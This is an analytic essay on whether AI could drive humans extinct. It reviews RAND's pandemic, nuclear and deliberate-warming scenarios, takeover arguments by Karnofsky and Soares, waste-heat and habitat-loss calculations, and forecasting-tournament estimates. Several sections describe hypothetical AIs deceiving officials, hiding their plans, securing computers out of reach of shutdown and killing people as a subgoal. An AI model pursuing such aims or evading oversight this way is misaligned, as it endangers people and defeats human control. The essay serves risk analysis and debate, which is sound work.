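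Vermeer expects that some communities would inevitably isolate themselves once they understood the danger. The AI would have to find another way to reach them. According to the report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" as the people who maintain it died. An attack could therefore kill most of humanity but disable the AI before it reached the survivors.

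RAND assumed that an AI acting in the physical world would need either human help or robots that could do most kinds of work. *Yes RAND* objects that the report puts too much weight on robots, because an AI could hire or persuade people to help. This objection is fair for the start of an attack but less convincing for the end, when the helpers would be among the intended victims and have strong reason to stop.

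The team could not rule out that the pandemic scenario would cause extinction, but could not determine whether this was likely. Animal diseases give some reason to doubt it, since widespread species have survived even very deadly infections. But no intelligent attacker was looking for the animals those diseases missed.

### Deliberate warming

Ordinary climate change did not meet RAND's standard for an extinction threat. Vermeer expects people would look for places they could still live, even if they had to move to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team concluded that enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

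The Sociable quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". That is hard to reconcile with the Los Angeles Times column, which says the researchers thought extinction threats probably should be ruled out.

The warming scenario differs from the other two because extreme heat would affect every island and every isolated people, and would last for centuries, longer than any store of food. A nuclear winter affects some regions less than others and eventually ends, and a disease can miss an island. To survive the heat, people would need sealed, cooled shelters where they could grow food for many generations.

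The scenario's weak point is AI's role. The report acknowledges that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental" in causing the warming. An AI would have to direct chemical production on an enormous scale while hiding its purpose, its actions and their effects. The effects would be particularly hard to hide, because scientists measure the atmosphere and everyone would notice the warming. Governments that noticed in time could shut down the factories, but the gases last so long that stopping production would not undo the warming they had already caused.

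So the scenario refutes the hypothesis only if an AI could carry it out, which the team did not show. They did find that a physical means of killing everyone probably exists. That matters because the most natural reason for scepticism, that humans are too numerous and widespread for anything to kill them all, fails if the planet becomes uninhabitable.

### The four things an AI would need

Vermeer's team drew up a list of four requirements for an AI to cause extinction:

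1. It has the aim of causing human extinction.
2. It controls the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories.
3. It can persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover the plan in time.
4. It can keep operating without humans to maintain it.

Vermeer says an AI lacking any one of these would fail. He thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

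A list of conditions that must all hold can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If each of the four conditions had an independent 50% chance of being true of some future AI, the chance of all four would be about 6%. But the three abilities would probably improve together, since an AI that is good at planning and engineering would be better at all of them. If the AI had a 50% chance of having all three abilities and otherwise had none, and a separate 50% chance of having the aim, the chance of all four would be 25%.

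Some scenarios may also not need all four. Vermeer says an AI must outlast its maintainers because it would have to take further action after society began to collapse. That makes sense for a pandemic, which would leave isolated groups of survivors, but less sense for warming, because gases already in the air would keep heating the planet even if the AI stopped running. The Sociable lists the report's minimum requirements for the warming scenario as large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the aim of extinction, and doesn't mention surviving without people.

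An AI could also have less need to persuade people. With enough robots, it would depend less on human helpers, and if it already controlled governments, it would have less to hide. The Existential Risk Observatory makes a related objection, that an AI would take control first and could cause extinction later.

RAND's early 2025 assessment of these requirements will go out of date sooner than its physical findings, because better AI could come closer to deceiving officials, running factories or managing without human workers. Better AI does not add warheads to the world's arsenals or reduce the area of land where people live.

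### What three scenarios can show

RAND tested each method mostly by itself, which makes the reasoning easy to check and avoids guessing what a superintelligence would invent. But the Observatory objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods people already worry about.

One reader who commented on the reply defended RAND's narrow scope and asked for a concrete counterexample. The request is reasonable, since no evidence could disprove the claim that "a superintelligence would think of something". Still, the absence of a published counterexample is weak evidence of safety, partly because anyone who had found a good one would have reason to keep it secret. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, reaches a similarly cautious conclusion to RAND's, that extinction may seem unlikely but researchers cannot rule it out.

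Combining the threats would change the result more than adding new ones. RAND acknowledges that a capable attacker might use several methods together, and that a disease would not have to be as lethal if another attack followed it. Suppose three disasters each kill 99% of the people alive when they strike, and surviving one doesn't affect a person's chance of surviving the next. The first leaves 83 million people, the second 830,000 and the third 8,300. Rodriguez gives a range of population sizes in which she thinks extinction becomes more likely than not, and 8,300 is near the bottom of it.

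If all three disasters spare the same remote places, though, the second and third kill nobody new and 83 million people survive. The real outcome would depend on whether the disasters spared different places. A cold, dark decade and an infectious disease plausibly would, since an island that avoided the disease by turning away travellers would still be exposed to the cold.

An attacker that combined methods would also have to control more systems and keep more activities secret at the same time, and the damage from one attack could destroy the power supply or factories it needed for the next.

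The second disaster could also be natural. According to the report, a society reduced to a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people had survived to recover. Rodriguez's optimism about recovery depends partly on there being no second catastrophe, as does RAND's judgement that "a single nuclear winter" is unlikely to cause extinction.

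### Whether extinction would have to be intentional

RAND's report concludes that extinction in its three scenarios would be implausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". Vermeer writes that none of the three "could happen by accident".

This fits the eradication campaigns, where hunters who stopped early left survivors. A nuclear war could start by mistake, since the Lancet commission counted 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, according to Common Dreams. But if RAND is right about the physical effects, killing everyone who survived it would take a further, deliberate effort.

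The conclusion is weaker as a general rule. RAND assumed malice in its warming scenario and an attack in its pandemic scenario, so it is not surprising that both needed an attacker. The people who wiped out the passenger pigeon and the Rocky Mountain locust did not intend to. An AI that changed the atmosphere or took over farmland for some other purpose could endanger humans in the same way, and RAND did not study that case.

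Sienicki and Sienicki argue that catastrophic AI risk does not require hostility or an explicit intention to harm. The possible causes they give include mistakes by organisations and competitive pressure to deploy AI. Their argument does not directly contradict RAND's, because it also covers the collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human power, either of which could happen with billions of people still alive.

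An AI could meet RAND's first requirement, intent, without hating people or being given the aim of killing them. It might adopt killing people as a step towards another goal, for instance to stop them from interfering. The Lancet commission describes AI systems creating subgoals that lead them to seek human "disempowerment or elimination". So the finding that extinction needs intent offers little reassurance about AI whose goals its developers do not fully control.

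A human could supply the intention instead, and the AI would then only need to be able to help. According to the Los Angeles Times column, the RAND study is a reason to worry about people more than machines, because all three scenarios require human action. Few people would want to kill everyone, including themselves, but a capable AI could reduce the number of helpers that someone who did would need.

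### RAND's recommendations

Vermeer recommends cutting the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics. These steps would make extinction harder for any attacker, human or AI. He also supports AI safety research, partly because it would reduce smaller but more certain harms.

He rejects shutting down AI development as a precaution. He argues that people care a great deal about its likely benefits and should not give them up to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". The Existential Risk Observatory calls RAND's approach "wait and see" and considers it irresponsible.

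The study does little to settle that dispute. Whether the benefits justify the risk depends on how large they are, how likely extinction is and how much a pause would reduce the danger. Vermeer's team chose not to estimate the probability of extinction, so its opposition to a shutdown is a judgement about values and policy, and does not follow from its analysis of the three scenarios.

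## Extinction after humans lose control

An AI that already controlled the world would not have to kill everyone at once. This is the Existential Risk Observatory's main objection to RAND, based on the claim that breaking human resistance takes far fewer deaths than extinction. The AI would still need a reason to kill the survivors. The most common suggestion is that its factories and power plants would make Earth uninhabitable as a side effect, whether or not killing people was one of its goals.

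### Conquest without mass killing

The Observatory gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed, by the Observatory's count, 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The country had nine million inhabitants, so the bombing killed about one in 8,000.

The example leaves out the rest of the invasion. By the time the Dutch commander surrendered, the German army had been fighting in the country for four days, more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers had died, and the Germans had threatened to bomb Utrecht next. Still, the dead made up well under 0.1% of the population. The Soviet Union lost about one person in seven in the same war and never surrendered. What people expected from defeat probably explains much of the difference. Most Dutch people expected to live through an occupation, while Germany was killing Soviet civilians and prisoners by the million. People who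 believed that an AI meant to kill them all would have little reason to surrender, so the AI would have to hide that aim or make resistance impossible.

Events after the Dutch surrender support the Observatory more strongly. The occupiers and their helpers murdered about 102,000 of the 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands, nearly 90 times the toll in Rotterdam. They were able to do this because they controlled the police, the railways and the population registers. More than a quarter of the Jews survived, many of them in hiding. Germany's defeat ended the killing, but after a worldwide takeover there would be no outside army to end it.

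Unlike Germany in the Netherlands, an AI would begin without an army. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs could make up for this with numbers, even if each were no more capable than a skilled person. Training an AI takes much more computing power than running it. By his estimate, the computers that trained the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, buy more computing power and recruit human allies. People could try to shut down the data centres, but Karnofsky expects the AIs to secure some computers out of their reach first. He assumes that the AIs would cooperate against humans, and leaves the reasons for another essay.

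An AI that had taken control could drive humans extinct slowly. If each generation were half the size of the one before, a population of 8.3 billion would fall below one person in 33 generations, or roughly 900 years. After 300 years, the limit in Redwood Research's definition of extinction, about four million people would still be alive. The AI would also have centuries to search for anyone who had hidden.

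Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome from extinction. Disempowered people have no influence over the future and no realistic way to regain it, but they may still be alive and even prosperous. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that people who hand over decisions are not disempowered as long as they can still take those decisions back. To get from disempowerment to extinction, the Observatory's argument needs a reason why the AI would not leave people alone.

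### Death as a side effect

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares gives three such reasons. He considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people but has some goal that more resources would help it achieve.

Soares's first reason is that living things contain energy. He estimates from memory that burning everything alive on a square metre of ground would yield ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there. This is a weak motive, since solar panels would collect as much in ten days. Soares replies that the AI could do both. Second, an AI might surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), and Earth would then freeze. Third, people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier for the AI than watching them forever.

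*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* uses the side-effect argument to answer people who expect remote communities to survive. A nuclear explosion has a limited radius and a pandemic runs into immunity, but an industry that keeps doubling stops only when it runs short of matter or energy. An isolated island would be no safer than a city. In the refuge calculation, such an industry would be a common cause, so extra refuges would barely help.

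The Rocky Mountain locust may have died out in this way, when farmers took over its last refuge.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Let T be the temperature in kelvin, which counts from absolute zero, and q the waste heat as a share of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give the warming as

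ΔT = T × [(1 + q)^¼ − 1]

Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over the whole surface and over day and night. If industry released another 10%, or 24 watts per square metre, as heat, Earth would have to warm until it radiated 10% more. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, and the fourth root of 1.1 is 1.024, so the temperature would have to rise by 2.4%. Earth radiates to space mostly from high in the atmosphere, where the temperature is about 255 K, and 2.4% of that is about 6°C. Balbi and Lingam apply the same percentage to the average surface temperature of 288 K, or 15°C, which gives 7°C.

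The real warming would probably be larger, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and the formula leaves this out. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 watts per square metre and, with such feedbacks, warms the planet by about 3°C. At that rate, 24 watts per square metre would warm it by about 18°C, although this is far outside the range for which scientists made the estimate.

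Today's waste heat is 0.04 watts per square metre, so it would have to grow about 600-fold to reach 10% of absorbed sunlight. How long that takes depends on the growth rate. Human energy use has grown by about 2% a year during the industrial era. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The table uses the surface temperature, leaves out feedbacks and assumes that waste heat grows at the same rate as output.

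| Warming | Likely effect | Waste heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Compared with today | Years at 2% growth | Years if it doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Possible worldwide collapse of ecosystems | 9% | 510 times | 315 | 9 |
| 12°C | Large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals | 18% | 1,050 times | 350 | 10 |
| 42°C | Earth starts losing its water to space | 72% | 4,300 times | 420 | 12 |
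| 85°C | The average surface temperature reaches 100°C | 181% | 10,800 times | 470 | 13 |

The danger is centuries away at 2% growth but about a decade away with yearly doubling. At that faster rate, the first and last rows are little more than four years apart. The oceans heat up slowly, so the actual temperature would lag behind these figures by years or decades. People would have that long to build cooled shelters or stop the machines.

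### Limits on industrial growth

Binder's estimate depends on how quickly machines could reproduce themselves. Factories today need workers, whose numbers grow slowly, but *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's series of essays, assumes that machines do all the work. Growth then depends on how long the economy's mines, factories and power plants would take to produce a second set. Binder calculates this from government tables of what each industry buys from the others. In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation, he says that output could double about once a year even under heavy regulation.

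That is a calculation of what is possible with current production methods. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* says Binder's figure describes the growth of an economy designed to expand as fast as it can, rather than the existing one. The reader had expected advanced computer chip production to be the main bottleneck, but doubts that it would prevent fairly rapid growth.

Energy also limits how fast a self-copying factory could multiply. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion*, a related essay, objects that the essay underestimates the doubling time of a factory that runs on solar panels. For example, if a panel needed a year to generate the energy to make a new panel and its share of the factory, the whole system would take at least about eight months to double. That would rule out a doubling time of weeks, but not Binder's figure of one year.

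Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, assume much slower growth and still reach alarming dates. They calculate that if energy use grows by 15% a year, waste heat will bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. AI's electricity use has grown at that rate for the past five years, but they apply the rate to all the energy the world uses. AI used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, several hundred times less than the world's total energy use. If only AI's demand grew by 15% a year, reaching the same point would take roughly another 40 years. They also list factors that could slow AI's growth much earlier, including the price of electricity, more efficient computers and a shortage of human-written text for training.

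Heat would also be a problem for an AI, since its computers need cooling, so it might move much of its industry into space. Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works for the rocket company Blue Origin, note that several companies already plan data centres in orbit. This would keep the waste heat off Earth, but people would still freeze if the AI eventually used most of the Sun's light.

### Habitat loss

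Solar power on the ground warms Earth less than nuclear or fossil power, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. The extra heat comes from light that Earth would have reflected. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, warming Earth by 6°C would require perfectly black panels over about a fifth of its surface, an area equal to about 70% of all land. A solar-powered industry confined to land would therefore take most of the world's forests and farms before overheating became the main problem.

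Ecologists estimate how many species such a loss would wipe out from the species-area relation:

S = cA^z

S is the number of species in an area A, c depends on the region and the kind of life, and z describes how quickly the number rises with area. A common value for z is about 0.25. If only a tenth of a habitat remains, 0.1^0.25, or 56%, of its species survive and 44% die out.

| Habitat lost | Species lost if z = 0.15 | If z = 0.25 | If z = 0.35 |
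|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| 90% | 29% | 44% | 55% |
| 99% | 50% | 68% | 80% |
| 99.99% | 75% | 90% | 96% |

The estimate is sensitive to z, which varies between regions and groups of species. Critics also say that the estimate tends to exaggerate extinctions, because ecologists draw the curve by counting the species they find as they survey larger areas. They can count a species after finding one individual, but wiping it out means destroying the habitat of every individual. If bulldozers clear 90% of a forest at random, a species that lives in one small spot has a 90% chance of losing it. A species with ten scattered populations has a 35% chance of losing them all, and one with 50 has a 0.5% chance.

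The formula also treats cleared land as useless to wildlife, although some animals do well on it, such as the passenger pigeons that ate corn. It does not predict when species will die out, either. Species can linger for decades in a habitat too small to sustain them, so a count soon after the clearing may miss extinctions that are still to come.

The formula is a poor guide to human extinction because it predicts a number of species, not the fate of any particular one. Humans live on every continent and can farm many kinds of land. Losing 90% of the world's farmland would starve billions of people, but the remaining tenth could still feed hundreds of millions. Humans would go extinct as a side effect only if the AI's industry took or spoiled practically all the land and sea that people could live from.

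### Whether the AI would still need people

AI Impacts, a research group, points out that an AI would probably destroy itself if it suddenly killed everyone, because people run the power plants and make the spare parts. AI's specialised chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job, and rival companies have struggled to copy it.

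A superintelligence might work out how to do all this itself, but it could not be sure without trying. AI Impacts argues that people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI could instead persuade the engineers to keep working, but it would need a great many people in several countries to cooperate. One reader objects that AI Impacts overstates the difficulties because it never looks for ways around them, which an AI in that position would do.

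AI Impacts makes a good case against sudden extinction in a world like today's. Its argument is much weaker against an AI that takes control first, since such an AI could keep people alive and working until it had replaced them. AI's need for human workers also protects people only while it lasts, and companies are trying to end it for commercial reasons. In a CNN report that Scripps News republished, Soares said that once robots can build power plants and more robots, humans may "silently cross the point of no return". The same report notes that Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own target dates for selling humanoid robots, which is an easier goal than having them build each other.

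### Whether it would spare them

An AI that no longer needed people might still let them live, because it would give up so little by doing so. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this objection in a comment on Soares's essay. He guesses that keeping Earth habitable would delay the AI's expansion by about a month, and that killing everyone would increase its resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. A very slight preference for keeping people alive would be enough for it to spare them. Humans routinely spend a larger share of their wealth on things they care about only a little, such as preserving the environment.

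Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agrees that the AI would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources within its reach. Most of that loss would come from delay. If those resources would move out of reach over ten billion years as the universe expands, a month's delay would lose the AI about one part in 120 billion.

Greenblatt also describes cases in which such a slight preference would fail. If an impatient AI valued everything 10% less for each year it had to wait, it would lose almost 1% of the total value by delaying a month. Several AIs might also be in a race. If two equal rivals were doubling their industry every year and one paused for a month, its industry would stay about 6% smaller than the other's for as long as both kept growing. An AI with a very small preference for human survival might also never act on it, as people and organisations often fail to do easy things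 that they rank very low.

Greenblatt notes that even if the AI acted on its slight preference for keeping people alive, it could boil the oceans and keep some people in a shelter. A slight preference also wouldn't protect people whose deaths helped the AI win. Christiano considers a war between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because a few days' advantage could matter a great deal in a war. He also worries that weaker AIs might carry out threats or be unable to make people harmless without killing them.

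Soares replied that his essay was only about AIs with no concern for people. He thinks an AI might well care slightly about something similar to humans, but could satisfy this by building an improved imitation of them. He also doubts there would be long wars over resources, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead. Another commenter pointed out that guarding every person with several superintelligences, to address the danger of humans building a rival, would also take few resources.

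In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against a cruder version of the objection, that an AI would leave Earth alone because there is so much energy elsewhere. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who wants it. Earth also moves, so a fixed gap in the solar collectors around the Sun would have to run all the way around Earth's orbit and would let out about one part in 23,000 of the light.

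The comparison shows that an AI would not have a reason to keep people alive just because doing so took few resources, but Christiano and Greenblatt do not claim that it would. They argue that an AI might have some other reason, perhaps because its training involved people so heavily, and that even a weak reason would be enough when few resources are needed. So the disagreement is about what a superintelligence would care about, and none of them has evidence from an actual one. Greenblatt adds that the same training could leave an AI wanting to change people in ways that amount to killing them, though he considers this unlikely.

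### Whether people could pay their way

People might also survive by being useful. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that humans and AIs would be good at different things, so both could gain by specialising and trading. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it holds even if the AI is better at everything.

Suppose an AI can make 100 chips or do 50 repairs in an hour, while a person can make one chip or do two repairs. For each repair, the AI gives up making two chips, while the person gives up making only half a chip. If they agree to trade one chip for each repair, the person gets two chips an hour instead of one, and the AI ends up with one more chip per repair than if it had done the repair itself.

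But the person also uses land and energy. The AI gains two chips from an hour of the person's work. If it could make five chips an hour with the resources that keep the person alive, it would gain more by taking those resources. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which could still pull carts after the car arrived, but often not profitably enough to pay for their hay. A reader of *AGI will not make labor worthless* similarly objects that comparative advantage may guarantee people work but not enough to eat.

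Another answer in the essay is that people would own the wealth AI creates and could live on it. This is reasonable for an economy that humans still govern, but after a loss of control, people would own only what the AI let them keep.

### The dispute over mechanisms

In September 2026 an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and said the company's work was too dangerous. His resignation set off a public argument about how an AI could kill everyone. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN that "you need to be able to prove or disprove" scientific claims, or they resemble religious ones.

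Some predictions of extinction have a date, and anyone certain that everyone would be dead by 2036 could turn out to be wrong. But most forecasters give a probability. Survival would hardly count against a forecast of a 10% chance of extinction, because that forecast also implies a 90% chance of survival. If extinction did happen, nobody would be left to record that the forecaster had been right to worry.

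In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) had already asked whether science could examine the danger. They studied the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, and took no position on whether it is true. An experiment would be reckless unless people already knew the hypothesis was false, so they looked at what a theoretical model would need. The model would have to represent humans as made of smaller parts instead of just labelling some actions "harm", allow the AI to take apart almost anything, and include the possibility that everyone dies. It would also have to give the AI a realistic way around its restrictions, such as copying itself or acting through people.

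Each requirement makes the model more complicated, but experts can prove something with it only if they can work out the AI's best strategy. They can do that for simple games, which leave out most of what matters, but not for a realistic simulation of the world. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger even if it is real. This partly supports Khlaaf, since it means the hypothesis may be untestable as a whole, but it does not rule out the danger.

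Parts of the argument are easier to test. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path to extinction into steps, which include the first harmful event, its spread, the failure to stop it and the failure of survivors to recover. They say that each step needs its own evidence. Researchers can measure how fast automated factories copy themselves, or test whether an AI can run a chip plant without staff. If factories took ten years to double, waste heat would take about 90 years, instead of nine, to warm Earth by 6°C. The physics of waste heat is already well established. The evidence is thinnest on whether an AI could take control and whether it would care about people.

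Critics in the CNN report also objected to particular mechanisms. Khlaaf said nuclear facilities are separate from the public internet, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, had to get in on a USB drive. That example also shows the separation can fail when somebody carries a drive inside. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, said designing a pathogen is much easier than producing one that works, and that laws and controls on supplies already stop most people who might try. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that a smarter AI could trick a person into helping, since researchers already ask AI which experiments to run.

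Soares thinks such details miss the point, because he is worried about an AI that could start with almost nothing and invent better technology than people have. Xing called this kind of reasoning "handwaving" and said that laws and regulations need a chain of physical evidence. Soares is right that one can sometimes predict a result without knowing how it will come about, such as a leading chess program beating an amateur. But people are confident in that prediction because such programs have already won a great many games, and there is no similar record of conflicts between a superintelligence and humanity.

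## Forecasts of catastrophe and forecasts of extinction

Humans have never faced a superintelligence, so any estimate of the probability that one would cause extinction has to rely on people's judgement. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is especially useful because the same people forecast catastrophe and extinction separately. It ended a month before ChatGPT came out, so its forecasts are a better guide to the gap between the two risks than to the size of either today.

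### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The others were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over periods of up to two years. The participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts over four stages. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, they could win prizes for good written arguments.

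The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasts for that year, so it rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts, a method it calls reciprocal scoring.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity (at least 830 million people today) within five years. It counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. The table gives each group's median forecast for AI.

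| Forecasters | By | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| Superforecasters | 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% |
| Superforecasters | 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI experts | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 6% |
| AI experts | 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| AI experts | 2100 | 12% | 3% | 25% |

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says the organisers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to shared estimates. The two groups did not reach shared estimates, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others.

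### The chance that a catastrophe becomes extinction

The last column of the table uses the rule for conditional probability:

P(extinction, given catastrophe) = P(extinction) / P(catastrophe)

Dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe gives the share of catastrophes that would end in extinction, provided every extinction is also a catastrophe. That is practically certain here, because to fall below 5,000 by 2100, the population would have to shrink by about 17% a year on average, which means losing well over 10% in some five-year period. For 2100, the superforecasters' medians give 0.38/2.13, or 18%, and the experts' give 3/12, or 25%. Both groups' figures suggest that at least three in four AI catastrophes would leave 5,000 or more people alive.

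A ratio of medians is only a rough guide, because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 4% and 20%, and the chance of extinction at 0.5%, 0.04% and 10%, respectively. The medians are 4% and 0.5%, which implies that one catastrophe in eight ends in extinction. But two of the forecasters think one in two does, and the third thinks one in a hundred does.

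The ratio also changes with the choice of forecasters. Among the fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, the median forecasts for 2100 were 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, a ratio of 5%. The equivalent group of experts had only five members, and its ratio was 8%. Hadshar notes that nobody knows whether skill at predicting other people's forecasts carries over to predicting events decades away. The superforecasters may have scored well partly because many of them already knew how the others thought.

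Estimates of very low probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, the median answer was 5% in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another that asked for odds. Experts and superforecasters are probably less affected by the way a question is asked, but nobody tested them in the same way.

With those cautions, the superforecasters' medians for other dangers by 2100 make an interesting comparison.

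| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Natural disasters, such as asteroid strikes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered disease | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural disease | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but by their figures an AI catastrophe would be about ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction. This is plausibly because an AI could keep killing people after the initial disaster, whereas a nuclear war would end. They also rated engineered disease as no more likely than nuclear war to kill nearly everyone, while RAND's team considered it the more serious extinction threat.

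### Why they expected survivors

Many of the tournament's teams argued that killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely difficult. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, 400 times the threshold, and that about 10,000 people belong to groups that avoid outside contact. Another argued that an AI would have no more reason to hunt down villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons, since neither could threaten it.

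Some teams pointed out that the argument does not cover an AI whose industry makes the planet uninhabitable. Others suggested that humans could die in a war between AIs.

### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks trying to work out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Even so, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

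"Existential catastrophe" here meant either extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years. Participants also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Concerned group | Sceptics | Ratio between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 60% of people | 32% | 1% | 32 |
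| AI causes an existential catastrophe | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |

The two groups' answers in the top row differ by a factor of 32, so most of their disagreement was about whether AI would kill billions of people. If they had disagreed only about whether a few people would survive, those answers would have been similar. The sceptics' figures also fall much more steeply from one row to the next, which suggests that they were also much more confident that the survivors would recover.

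The Forecasting Research Institute lists the difficulty of killing everyone as one of four main sources of disagreement. The others are how soon AI will far surpass humans, how often AIs will develop goals that lead to extinction, and how well society will respond. One sceptic gave the example of Iqaluit, a Canadian town of almost 10,000 people that outsiders can reach only by air or sea. The sceptics also argued that a weapon capable of killing everyone would still be enormously difficult to use everywhere.

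The concerned group replied that a superintelligence could change the world first. One member imagined an AI that became popular by making people richer, then used its influence to develop the world until it knew where everyone was and could reach almost everyone. This is a serious objection to counting today's remote villages as refuges, because development could end their isolation without violence. But people would have to trust and cooperate with the AI for years, during which they might notice the danger.

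The concerned group also attributed most of the extinction risk to deliberate action. Their median forecasts were a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, a 3% chance that it would do so unintentionally and a 0.5% chance that people would do so by misusing AI. The sceptics' medians were 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.03%.

The sceptics were not confident that AI would turn out well in the long run. They gave a 30% chance that within 1,000 years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human lives very bad, compared with the concerned group's 40%. But they expected the danger to come later. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

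### How accurate the tournament has been

When the Forecasting Research Institute first checked the forecasts' accuracy, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*.

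This weakens the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, since some of them had doubted that advanced AI would arrive this century. But faster progress would not have closed the whole gap with the experts. The superforecasters who answered a survey after the tournament had given a median extinction risk by 2100 of 0.225% in the tournament. In the survey, their median was 1% if AI that could fully replace human labour arrived by 2070. The experts' corresponding medians were 2% and 6%.

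The accuracy check does not show that the experts were right about extinction either. The two groups were about equally accurate on the short-term questions overall, and a person's accuracy on those questions was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risks. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) adds that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and that they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

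The experts may not have been typical of their fields, either. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long worked on AI risk.

### Newer forecasts

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% over the next decade (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). Spread evenly, that is more than 1% a year, compared with about 0.04% a year for the tournament's AI experts, who gave 3% over 78 years. Hubinger was giving a personal view and considers the risk from current models low, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*.

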